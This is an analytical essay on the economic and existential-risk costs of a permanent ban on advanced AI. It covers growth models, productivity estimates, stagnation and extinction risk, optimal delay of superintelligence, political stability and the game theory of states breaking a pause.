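The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people get better at finding them. Growth has sped up over the long run, which suggests that this improvement has usually outweighed the added difficulty. Research tools account for much of the improvement, so a ban that holds them back would weaken what has kept progress going.

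### A shrinking population

The example assumes constant research effort, which could be too optimistic. Jones points out that women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population stable without immigration. In the 2019 United Nations data he used, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. China's has since fallen to about 1.0.

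Most growth models assume a constant or growing population. Jones solves these models for a shrinking population, in which fewer people have new ideas each year. If the population falls by 1% a year and productivity initially grows by 1%, income per person levels off at 60 to 90% above today's while the population keeps shrinking. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet. With a constant population, income has no such ceiling because people always produce some new ideas, though more and more slowly.

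With b at 3, a shrinking population permanently limits income to 1.59 times today's, the same level that a constant research effort reaches after one century. Collateral damage that cuts research productivity by 20% lowers this ceiling to 1.50, again a loss of about 5%.

Jones also finds that a society can wait too long to encourage larger families. After that point, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because there are so few researchers relative to what they would need to discover that an extra child adds almost nothing to progress. In his main calibration, this happens once productivity growth drops below 0.1% a year. Under the assumptions of the example, growth would reach that level after about 118 years. A ban that cut research productivity by 20% would bring this forward by only six years, to about 112.

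Jones says that none of this is a forecast. Longer lives could keep the population growing, and groups with large families could become a larger share of it. He names AI as another possible way to avoid this outcome, since it might produce enough ideas to make up for having fewer people. A permanent ban would deliberately remove that option.

The number of researchers could also rise for decades even as the population shrinks. Sam Kortum of Yale, whose work in the 1990s helped establish these models, asked in his 2022 discussion of Jones's paper whether population size is the key to technological progress. Many talented people in China and India, and many talented women everywhere, never got the chance to do research. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on this potential, but also highlights his estimate that 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s came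 from temporary sources, including longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research, neither of which can keep rising forever. Growth would therefore probably slow in the long run even without a ban, and critics would be wrong to blame a ban for the whole slowdown.

### Damage that spreads or compounds

The 20% figure is an assumption, and a large one because it applies to every field. If a ban instead halved research productivity in fields that account for a tenth of the world's research and didn't affect the others, average research productivity would fall by 5%. Technology after a century would then be only about 1.3% lower. For the average to fall by 20%, a ban would have to damage something that nearly all researchers use.

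Fields depend on one another's results, so a simple average across fields may understate the harm when one important field falls behind. Computing is the obvious example, because slower progress in chips would affect almost every field.

The other way to get a large loss is for the damage to grow every year. Suppose that better computers and software would have raised research productivity by 1% a year, and that a ban stops this improvement completely. With a constant number of researchers and b at 3, the results are:

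| | Tools keep improving | Tools stop improving | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | 1.83 | 1.59 | 13% |
| After 300 years | 3.88 | 2.15 | 44% |

A single 20% cut would cause a loss of only about 6% after 300 years. Under a permanent ban, the yearly improvement in tools therefore matters much more than researchers' initial loss, so the draft agreement's limits on chip research are more worrying for growth than its limits on training run size. But even strict limits would probably not stop all improvement, since researchers would still get better microscopes, cheaper sensors and better ordinary software.

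Knowledge can also disappear. Jones assumes that people never forget a useful idea, but notes that if knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards in a shrinking population would eventually fall instead of levelling off. Modern libraries make losing knowledge unlikely in most fields. The loss is more likely for skills that people learn from one another, such as running an advanced chip factory, if a ban prevents engineers from using them for a generation.

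### AI that replaces researchers

The losses described so far are small compared with the possible benefits of AI that can do research by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much of this work as people do, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

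In the growth model, a century of progress at 1% a year raises A to 2.72. Reaching that level in ten years with b at 3 would require research effort to average about 64 times today's. That is impossible with human researchers, but not obviously impossible with software that anyone can copy. According to the paper, progress would probably be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow and expensive.

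Many economists expect something less dramatic, because the slowest steps in research hold up the rest. If AI made half the work instant and people still did the other half at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. Technology after a century would be 1.91 times today's level instead of 1.59.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews recent work on this question. Jones and Tonetti find that tasks that improve slowly hold down growth even when AI can automate both research and production. Davidson and colleagues find that growth could explode despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. No evidence yet settles which is right, because AI has only recently begun to do substantial parts of research on its own.

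Even in the cautious case, where AI only doubles the speed of research, giving it up would leave technology 17% lower after a century, more than three times the loss from the 20% cut. This is a forgone benefit, so it counts towards the total loss from a ban but not towards the collateral damage.

### What existing AI could add if it stopped improving

Some people think growth would speed up even under a ban, because companies have barely begun to use the AI they already have. New technologies often take decades to spread. American cities had electric power stations in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains in factories came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

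Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, from November 2025, gives a high estimate of what this could be worth. The company sampled 100,000 conversations with its AI model, Claude, and asked Claude how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. Extended to the whole economy, these savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade, roughly doubling its recent rate and leaving productivity about 20% higher than it would otherwise be.

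This estimate is probably too high for the next decade. Anthropic did not account for how slowly companies adopt AI, or for the time people spend on a task after the conversation ends, such as checking the answer. It also relied on estimates made by a product it sells. If the same total gain took 30 years to arrive, it would add about 0.6 percentage points a year.

At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines do not explain, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI could profitably affect in that time, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. The gap between 0.66% and 20% comes mostly from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can help with and how much time it saves on each.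 Only a small part comes from the two estimates using different measures of productivity.

Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings from AI on experiments with early models, so his figure is probably too low for the models that a ban would freeze today. The high estimate may be too high, since AI has increased the number of releases programmers make far less than the amount of code they write. The gain from frozen AI probably lies between the two estimates, perhaps several per cent spread over a few decades.

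| Estimate | Gain | Would it survive a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Up to 0.66% over ten years | Mostly |
| Anthropic, current models | About 20% over ten years | Mostly, if chips are available |
| Anthropic's milder scenario for 2030 | 8.3% by 2030 | Only in part |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 | 32.4% by 2030 | No |

The last two rows come from scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026, as summarised in i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*. Both rows compare American output with what it would be in a world without AI. In the milder scenario, companies adopt AI more slowly than it improves, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work, probably after learning to improve itself, and growth reaches 15% a year. Anthropic does not present either scenario as a prediction.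 Its economists think it could become clear in the next year or two which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

Two other economists, Ben Moll and Alex Imas, dismiss the most extreme forecasts, which predict double-digit growth within the next decade. In an essay described in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), they calculate that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would require growth of 16.6% a year. If AI would add less to growth than those forecasts predict, a ban would also sacrifice less growth.

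Growth above 5% a year looks unlikely if AI stopped improving in 2027, though a few optimists expect it because engineers would keep adapting AI to robots. Even Anthropic's estimate for current models would raise American productivity growth only to about 4%. Robots also learn partly in simulations that need a lot of computing power, which a ban would limit. The draft agreement's optional cap on chip production could slow office uses of AI as well, since every new user needs time on a chip.

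Frozen AI could help researchers too, but the gain would run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares improvements in AI's efficiency to population growth, because more efficient AI lets the same chips run more automated researchers. If the number of automated researchers stops growing, they cannot sustain exponential growth, just as a fixed number of people cannot. A 25% boost to research productivity from today's models would cancel a 20% loss from the ban.

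Most of the gains from spreading today's AI would arrive with or without a ban, so they would not reduce the income lost to a ban, but they would make that loss harder to see. If today's AI raised incomes by 10% over the first 30 years, incomes would grow faster than the growth model alone predicts, and few people would notice that research had slowed. The slowdown would become visible only after companies had finished adopting the old models.

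## Whether a stagnant civilization is more likely to suffer catastrophe

Some philosophers and economists think a civilization whose technology stops improving is more likely to destroy itself, or to die out in a disaster it could have learned to prevent. This is a stronger argument against a ban than lower incomes alone, which make a weak case because few people would accept a 10% risk of extinction so that their descendants could be 5% richer.

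### Permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth's intelligent life prematurely, or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for a good future. Besides extinction, he includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.

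Humanity could stagnate by collapsing and never recovering, by collapsing and recovering repeatedly, or by levelling off not far above today's technology. A permanent AI ban could lead to the third outcome. By Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably, because he compares it with everything people might otherwise have achieved.

A supporter of the ban could reply that people might still reach technological maturity without AI, only later. Under the growth model in the previous section, the delay could be very long. If research effort never rises and ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones assumes, technology in 10,000 years will be only 6.7 times today's level.

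The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation would be dangerous. He compares humanity to a climber without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is and will be safe only at the top. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels because they had no good replacement. MacAskill fears that humanity could get stuck at a level of technology where, for example, engineered diseases are easy to make and hard to stop. He notes that a single innovative society could end a global stagnation, but a worldwide ban would prevent this in the fields it restricts.

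A ban on AI would not freeze all technology, though. People could still use solar panels, install air filters and stockpile respirators. MacAskill's argument applies to a ban only if the missing defences need advanced AI or much better computers.

### A model of growth and survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn this argument into mathematics. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who runs an AI-focused investment firm. They begin with the hazard rate, the chance per year of a man-made existential catastrophe, and assume that it depends on the level of technology. If X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is:

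S = e^(−X)

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risk of catastrophe falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. If technology stops at a level that carries any constant risk, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years.

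Faster progress reduces the risk of catastrophe because civilization spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If technology advances twice as fast through a certain range, people face the dangers there for half as long.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard rate might eventually fall. In their full model, people consume a share x of what technology A lets them produce and give up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is:

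δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β

Here δ₀ is a constant, α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much sacrifices for safety reduce it. While people are poor, they adopt risky technologies because they badly want the extra consumption. Once they are rich, more consumption adds little to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend heavily on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. The paper calls this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in the economics of inequality. The hazard rate falls fast enough for long-term survival only if γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. The paper uses 1.5 as a central estimate of γ, based on economics research.

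In one illustration, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year now and starts to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

In this illustration, freezing technology today would make humanity safer for roughly three centuries, because people would avoid the years when the hazard rate is highest. After that, a frozen civilization would be less likely to have survived than a growing one, and the gap would keep widening.

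A ban that slows technology does less harm than a freeze, but the harm can still be large. If a ban cut research productivity by 20% in every field, civilization would spend 25% longer at each level of technology. X would rise from 0.43 to 0.54, and the chance of survival would fall from 65% to 58%. That drop is equivalent to a one-off extinction risk of about 10%, so it would cancel the benefit of removing a risk of that size from superintelligence. A 5% cut would raise X to 0.45 and lower the chance of survival only to about 64%.

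These results assume that technology would otherwise grow 2% a year for ever, which may be impossible without AI. If technology instead grows in proportion to t^k, where t is time, long-term survival is possible only if:

k > (β + γ − 1) ÷ ((β − α) × (γ − 1))

With the model's illustrative values (α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5), k must be above 5 for catastrophe to be avoidable. But when research effort is constant and ideas get harder to find at Jones's rate, k is only about one-third, so an eventual catastrophe is certain whether or not the ban damages other fields. The main cause would be the lack of AIs doing research, a forgone benefit of AI. Collateral damage would make matters only slightly worse.

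*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a simpler model, in which each year brings some chance of leaving the dangerous period for good. The paper does not tie this chance to AI, but its equation can show how a slowdown could change the risk of extinction. If the chance of leaving is 2% a year and the risk of extinction during that period is 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 4.7%. If a ban halved the chance of leaving to 1% a year, the total risk would be about 9%.

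### When stagnation is safer

The argument changes if the danger comes from inventing new technologies instead of living with existing ones. Suppose scientists will eventually make 100 risky inventions, each with a 0.1% chance of destroying civilization when someone first tries it. The total risk is 9.5% whether they take 50 years or 500, and the only way to avoid it is to stop inventing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the risk from developing new technology "transition risk". In their model, the risk per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If technology moves twice as fast, the risk from any given stretch of progress changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). It stays the same if ζ is 1, doubles if ζ is 2, and falls by about 29% if ζ is 0.5. Good policy can make faster progress safer, because a measure such as monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against many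 experiments at once. But they accept that complete stagnation is the safest path if all the risk comes from new inventions.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made them in a kitchen from ordinary materials, a few people would probably have used them to destroy cities, and governments could not have stopped those people without extreme surveillance.

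A ban would mean fewer inventions, and so fewer chances of discovering a catastrophic one. The reduction could be large if superintelligence would otherwise compress a century of invention into a decade. However, Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology because he thinks it is unrealistic and would sacrifice so much that it could itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more hopeful about holding back particular dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. A ban on superintelligence that spared other fields would fit this approach, but broad limits on chips would slow beneficial and dangerous inventions alike.

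Most people face both kinds of danger, since nuclear weapons already exist and worse weapons may follow. In a newer version of the growth paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may well be high. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that even short-term stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects, but he accepted that growth might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

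The least convincing assumption in their model is that rich societies choose safety. In a forum discussion of the early work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their conclusion. In one of their examples, safety measures improve independently of technology, while technology adds to the danger. Faster technological progress can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. If treaties and institutions develop slowly regardless of scientific progress, slowing technology would give them time to catch up.

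### How often species die out naturally

Humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for at least 200,000 years, and perhaps 300,000, nearly all of it with stone tools. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. If that risk is μ, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − μ)^T, so a high risk would make such a long record very unlikely.

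The last row of the table applies the same method to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons.

| Record of survival | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving that long at this risk | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | Less than 1 in a million | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.11% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 10% | 0.011% |
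| The nuclear age, 81 years | 1 in 35 | 10% | 94% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 870,000. The record could understate the risk, because nobody would be here to study it if humanity had died out, but they argue that this bias is unlikely to change the limits much. The limits also fit the rate at which other mammals go extinct.

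Natural hazards therefore give little reason to fear a long ban. Even if they had a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, it would take about 600,000 years for the cumulative chance to reach 50%. A civilization that stayed at today's level of technology could also still track asteroids and make vaccines. Severe pandemics are much more frequent, but none in recorded history has come close to killing everyone.

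Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the historical record does not show that man-made dangers are small. Eighty-one years without a fatal nuclear war is consistent with almost any level of risk that experts take seriously. People under a ban would still have nuclear weapons and modern biology, so they could not return to the level of risk that earlier humans faced.

### The break-even calculation

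Suppose that a ban removes a one-off extinction risk p from superintelligence but adds an extinction risk d in every century. After N centuries, the two risks are equal if:

1 − (1 − d)^N = p, or N = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − d)

Before that point, humanity is more likely to have survived with the ban. Afterwards, it is more likely to have survived without it.

| Risk from superintelligence | Ban adds 0.01% per century | Ban adds 0.1% per century | Ban adds 1% per century |
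|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 centuries | 10 centuries | 1 century |
| 10% | 1,054 centuries | 105 centuries | 10 centuries |
| 50% | 6,931 centuries | 693 centuries | 69 centuries |
| 90% | 23,025 centuries | 2,301 centuries | 229 centuries |

The variable d is only the risk that the ban adds, but it is easy to mistakenly use the total risk people would face under the ban. Nobody can measure d, and a tenfold change in it changes the answer about tenfold.

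In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI in the next century, and a risk of about 9% from everything else combined, mostly engineered diseases and dangers that nobody has foreseen. These are one philosopher's judgements, and part of the 9% comes from inventions that slower research would postpone.

If superintelligence would end all these other risks and a ban would keep them at 9% per century, the ban's harm would equal its benefit after little more than one century. But that harm is the loss of protection that superintelligence might give, which is a forgone benefit rather than collateral damage. If the ban's collateral damage made the other risks a tenth larger, it would add about 0.9% per century. That damage alone would take about 12 centuries to outweigh the ban's benefit.

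### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the ban works. If there is a 50% chance that someone soon builds superintelligence anyway, then with p at 10% and d at 1%, the break-even point falls from about 10 centuries to 5.4. If secret developers also take fewer precautions and their system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the ban removes no risk, because half of 20% is 10%, the same as p.

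Governments might also lift the ban. If safety research had by then cut AI's extinction risk from 10% to 2%, the delay would have been worthwhile as long as it lasted less than about 8.5 centuries, at an added risk of 1% per century. If a compute overhang had pushed AI's extinction risk above 10%, even a short ban would have made extinction more likely.

Most disasters would leave survivors. If civilization has a 5% chance of collapsing in a given century and one collapse in ten is permanent, the calculation should include only the 0.5% chance of permanent collapse. But survivors who rebuilt computers centuries later might have no treaty against superintelligence, so the risk the ban had removed would return.

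The largest omission is the value that humanity's future would lose under a ban. Let v be the value of that future under a ban, as a share of its value with safe superintelligence. Even if the ban adds no risk, it gives the better expected outcome only if v is greater than 1 − p. This means v must be more than 90% if p is 10%, but only more than 10% if p is 90%.

### How long it would be worth waiting

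A government could delay superintelligence instead of building it now or never building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long a delay would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die.

Bostrom first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend this to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be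 33%.

When people can wait, each year of delay makes superintelligence safer but lets more of them die first. Let p₀ be the starting risk, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best delay is:

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help. The third column of the table applies this formula to six cases. The last column instead treats humanity as a single patient, with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% now and 1 in 870,000 after superintelligence.

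| Starting risk | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 170 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 90% | 1% | 26 years | 229 years |
| 90% | 10% | 15 years | 43 years |

Bostrom finds that long delays help living people only if the starting risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, most people would die during the wait with little benefit. Giving less weight to distant years, or assuming that people dislike gambling with their lives, usually makes the best delay longer but doesn't change this pattern. In a more detailed version of the analysis, he often finds it best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or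 a few years, because researchers can learn most from studying the real system.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent". Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He leaves future generations out of them, and a note on the online version says he might never write the planned analysis of extinction risk. The omission matters because an average person's risk of dying is 2.5% a year, while humanity's risk of extinction is probably far lower, so humanity can wait much longer for superintelligence than the people now alive can.

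In an earlier model of this trade-off, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the best time to launch AGI is when another year of safety work would add no more to the chance of success than another year of other dangers would take away. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be worth taking, even for humanity as a whole.

A ban's collateral damage also affects how long superintelligence should be delayed. Bostrom notes that if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, living people could wait much longer for it to become safe. A ban that held back medical research would postpone such treatments and make the delay more harmful.

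Waiting for ever is not the best option in either column of the table. In Bostrom's formula, a permanent ban is best for living people only if the starting risk is above about 97% and safety work achieves almost nothing. He warns that a worldwide ban could still become permanent, because no country would be left to continue the work. Healthy people with decades ahead of them might decide to wait, and by the time they were old, a younger generation with the same reason to wait could be in charge.

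## Low growth, political instability and pressure to end the ban

If a ban on advanced AI leaves people poorer than they expected, they may elect governments that want to end it, or their leaders may break it in secret.

### Why growth might affect politics

The economist Benjamin Friedman made the best-known case that growth shapes politics in his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. He argues that when most people's living standards are rising, societies tend to become more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more democratic. When living standards stagnate, societies often go backwards, however rich they already are. Friedman (2006), in *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, a lecture based on the book, explains the mechanism in three steps:

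1. People compare their living standard with what they or their families had in the past.
2. They also compare it with how the people around them live.
3. Doing well in one comparison makes people care less about the other.

In a growing economy, most people live better than they used to, so they object less when immigrants or poorer neighbours get ahead too. When growth stops, people can feel ahead only by comparing themselves with others, and not everyone can come out ahead. Friedman says there is ample evidence for the first two steps of this argument but calls the third "simply an assumption". Will Wilkinson's review, which has the same title as the book, praised its scholarship but criticised its "theoretical fragility".

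If Friedman is right, the collateral damage from a ban would have to be large to cause political trouble this way. At 1% growth a year, people are 35% richer than their parents were 30 years earlier. If a ban cut research productivity by 20% and growth fell to 0.8%, they would still be 27% richer. If growth fell to 0.25%, the rate the growth model gives after a century of constant research effort, they would be only 8% richer, but most of that slowdown would happen even without collateral damage.

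The distribution of income could easily matter more than the rate of growth. Friedman notes that American output grew by 2.6% a year over the five years to 2004, while the median income did not keep up with inflation. A government that shared slow growth widely might therefore face less discontent than one that let a few people take the gains from fast growth.

Some cases also fit Friedman's theory poorly. In the 1930s, Americans responded to the worst depression in their history by creating public pensions and unemployment insurance, a response Friedman treats as an exception. In his 2006 lecture, he expected China to become significantly more liberal and democratic if its incomes kept rising. Chinese incomes have more than tripled since then, but China is still a one-party state.

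People also need a way to know that they are poorer than they could have been. Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, argues that the Soviet system collapsed partly because its citizens and officials realised how far they had fallen behind the West. In 1990, the average Soviet living standard was a third of the American one. Under a worldwide AI ban, people would have no richer country to compare themselves with unless one broke the ban and prospered.

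### Zero-sum thinking

The best recent evidence on growth and political attitudes comes from *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026). Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one person or group gains only at the expense of another. The researchers surveyed about 20,400 US residents on whether they believed this about trade between countries and about relations between citizens and non-citizens, ethnic groups, and rich and poor. They combined each person's answers into an index from 0 to 1. People with higher scores were more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action and limits on immigration.

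Younger Americans, who grew up with slower growth, scored higher on zero-sum thinking than older ones. Age alone could explain this, so Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which covers many countries with different growth records. They compared 91,029 responses with economic growth in each person's country during the first 20 years of that person's life. People who grew up with faster growth thought in less zero-sum terms, even after the researchers accounted for age, year of birth and country.

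The effect is small. One extra percentage point of growth in every year of a person's youth is associated with a zero-sum thinking score about 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. If a ban reduced growth from 1% to 0.8%, the predicted rise in the score would be less than 0.001. For comparison, immigrants in the American survey scored 0.47 on average, and people with no recent immigrant ancestors scored 0.52, though the two surveys measure the belief differently.

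In the American data, people whose families have risen in the income ranking also think in less zero-sum terms. This is little evidence about the effects of a ban, because one family can rise in a ranking only if another falls, whether or not the economy grows.

It is also unclear whether zero-sum thinkers would oppose a ban. Someone who believes that AI companies can only get rich at workers' expense might want to keep it. But a treaty depends on countries trusting one another, and someone who sees trade as a contest between nations might suspect that the ban mainly benefits a rival.

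### Financial crises and slow growth

Voters react strongly to financial crises. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) studied 827 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% of the vote would rise to about 13%. Governments' majorities shrank, parliaments became more divided, and strikes, riots and demonstrations increased.

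Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect. Even severe slumps without a banking crisis had much weaker effects, so the loss of income alone cannot explain the result. A banking crisis is sudden, and voters can blame particular people for it, especially when governments rescue banks while other people lose their homes. Slow growth deprives people of income they would otherwise have gained, and no single day or decision stands out. Most of the effects of a crisis also fade within a decade, according to the researchers' summary, quoted by the economist Jérémie Cohen-Setton.

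On this evidence, public support for a ban could be most at risk in its first few years. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and a sudden ban could make many of those investments worthless. The study covers only systemic banking crises, so a fall in share prices alone would not count as one. But if banks had lent heavily to AI companies and could not recover the money, a ban could cause the kind of crisis that changes elections. Governments could reduce this risk by announcing the rules in advance and introducing them gradually.

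Japan is the best evidence that slow growth alone does not necessarily bring down a political system. Its property and share prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and output per person then grew by only about 0.8% a year until 2019. Yet the Liberal Democratic Party governed for all but about four years between 1990 and 2024, and far-right parties remained marginal despite a banking crisis in 1997. The nationalist party Sanseito broke through only in 2025, when it won 14 seats in an upper house election after prices had risen faster than wages for three years.

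Japan's experience is only partly reassuring. Its population was ageing, and output per working-age adult grew about as fast as in America from the late 1990s, so the headline figures understate how well many workers were doing. Japanese companies could also adopt technology invented elsewhere, but under a worldwide ban nobody could do this with restricted technology. And Japan's experience covers only three decades, while a permanent ban would have to last for centuries.

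### Why breaking the ban becomes more tempting

A ban can also fail without any public revolt, because a single government could decide to build advanced AI in secret. Suppose a project would bring that government a gain G, has a probability q of succeeding before anyone stops it, and costs K. If it fails, the government pays a penalty P, such as sanctions or an attack on its data centres. The project is worth trying if:

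q × G > K + (1 − q) × P

Suppose G is $1 trillion and q is 10%. If the project costs $100 billion, the government has no reason to try it even without a penalty. If better chips and methods cut the cost to $1 billion, deterring the government takes a penalty of at least $110 billion. If a larger stock of chips also lets the project finish sooner and raises q to 30%, the penalty has to be at least $427 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show why a ban that relies on AI being expensive would need ever stronger enforcement.

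Hard times could make governments more willing to gamble on secretly breaking the ban. A president who expects to be voted out may accept poor odds because he has little to lose if the project fails. Governments short of money might also cut spending on inspections, but they would have less to spend on secret projects too, so a recession does not always make cheating more likely.

The number of countries able to cheat matters at least as much. If two countries could build advanced AI and each independently had a 0.1% chance a year of breaking the ban, there would be an 82% chance that both would comply for a century. With 50 such countries, the chance that all would comply would be less than 1%. Peter Barnett warns that restraint will become harder if AI development spreads to more countries or if fewer of them align themselves with the United States or China.

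Barnett expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI companies would also be willing to punish other countries. This is plausible for the leaders who sign the treaty, but their successors a century later would not have seen the danger that led to the ban and might be much less willing to risk a war over it.

### When self-interest could sustain a moratorium

Some researchers think governments could keep a moratorium out of self-interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study two states that each choose once between pausing and racing to build superintelligence. In their model, racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be a catastrophe for both states. The researchers base the 15% on surveys of AI experts.

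A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C, and C can be greater than 1, because extinction is worse than losing to a rival. When the two states are equally capable, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause if:

C ≥ ½ × (W ÷ (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1, where B = (1 − s) ÷ σ

Here s is the chance that racing ends safely (0.85 in the paper), and σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is high, extra speed does less to guarantee victory. A state prefers to pause even if its rival races when:

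C ≥ ½ × (sW ÷ (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) − 1

The table applies these formulas to equally capable states. The first three rows use the paper's settings, and the last row lowers the risk from racing to 5%.

| Setting | C needed to keep a mutual pause | C needed to pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
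| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, if C is below 1.6, both states race even though each might prefer that neither did. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Leaders who believe that superintelligence would probably get out of control and kill everyone might put C far above 8.9.

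Whether a mutual pause holds also depends on the states' relative positions. If one state would win an equal race 88% of the time, it has no reason to break the pause in the first setting, whatever C is. The weaker state will keep the pause only if C is at least 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up. After a long ban, governments might not know which of them was ahead.

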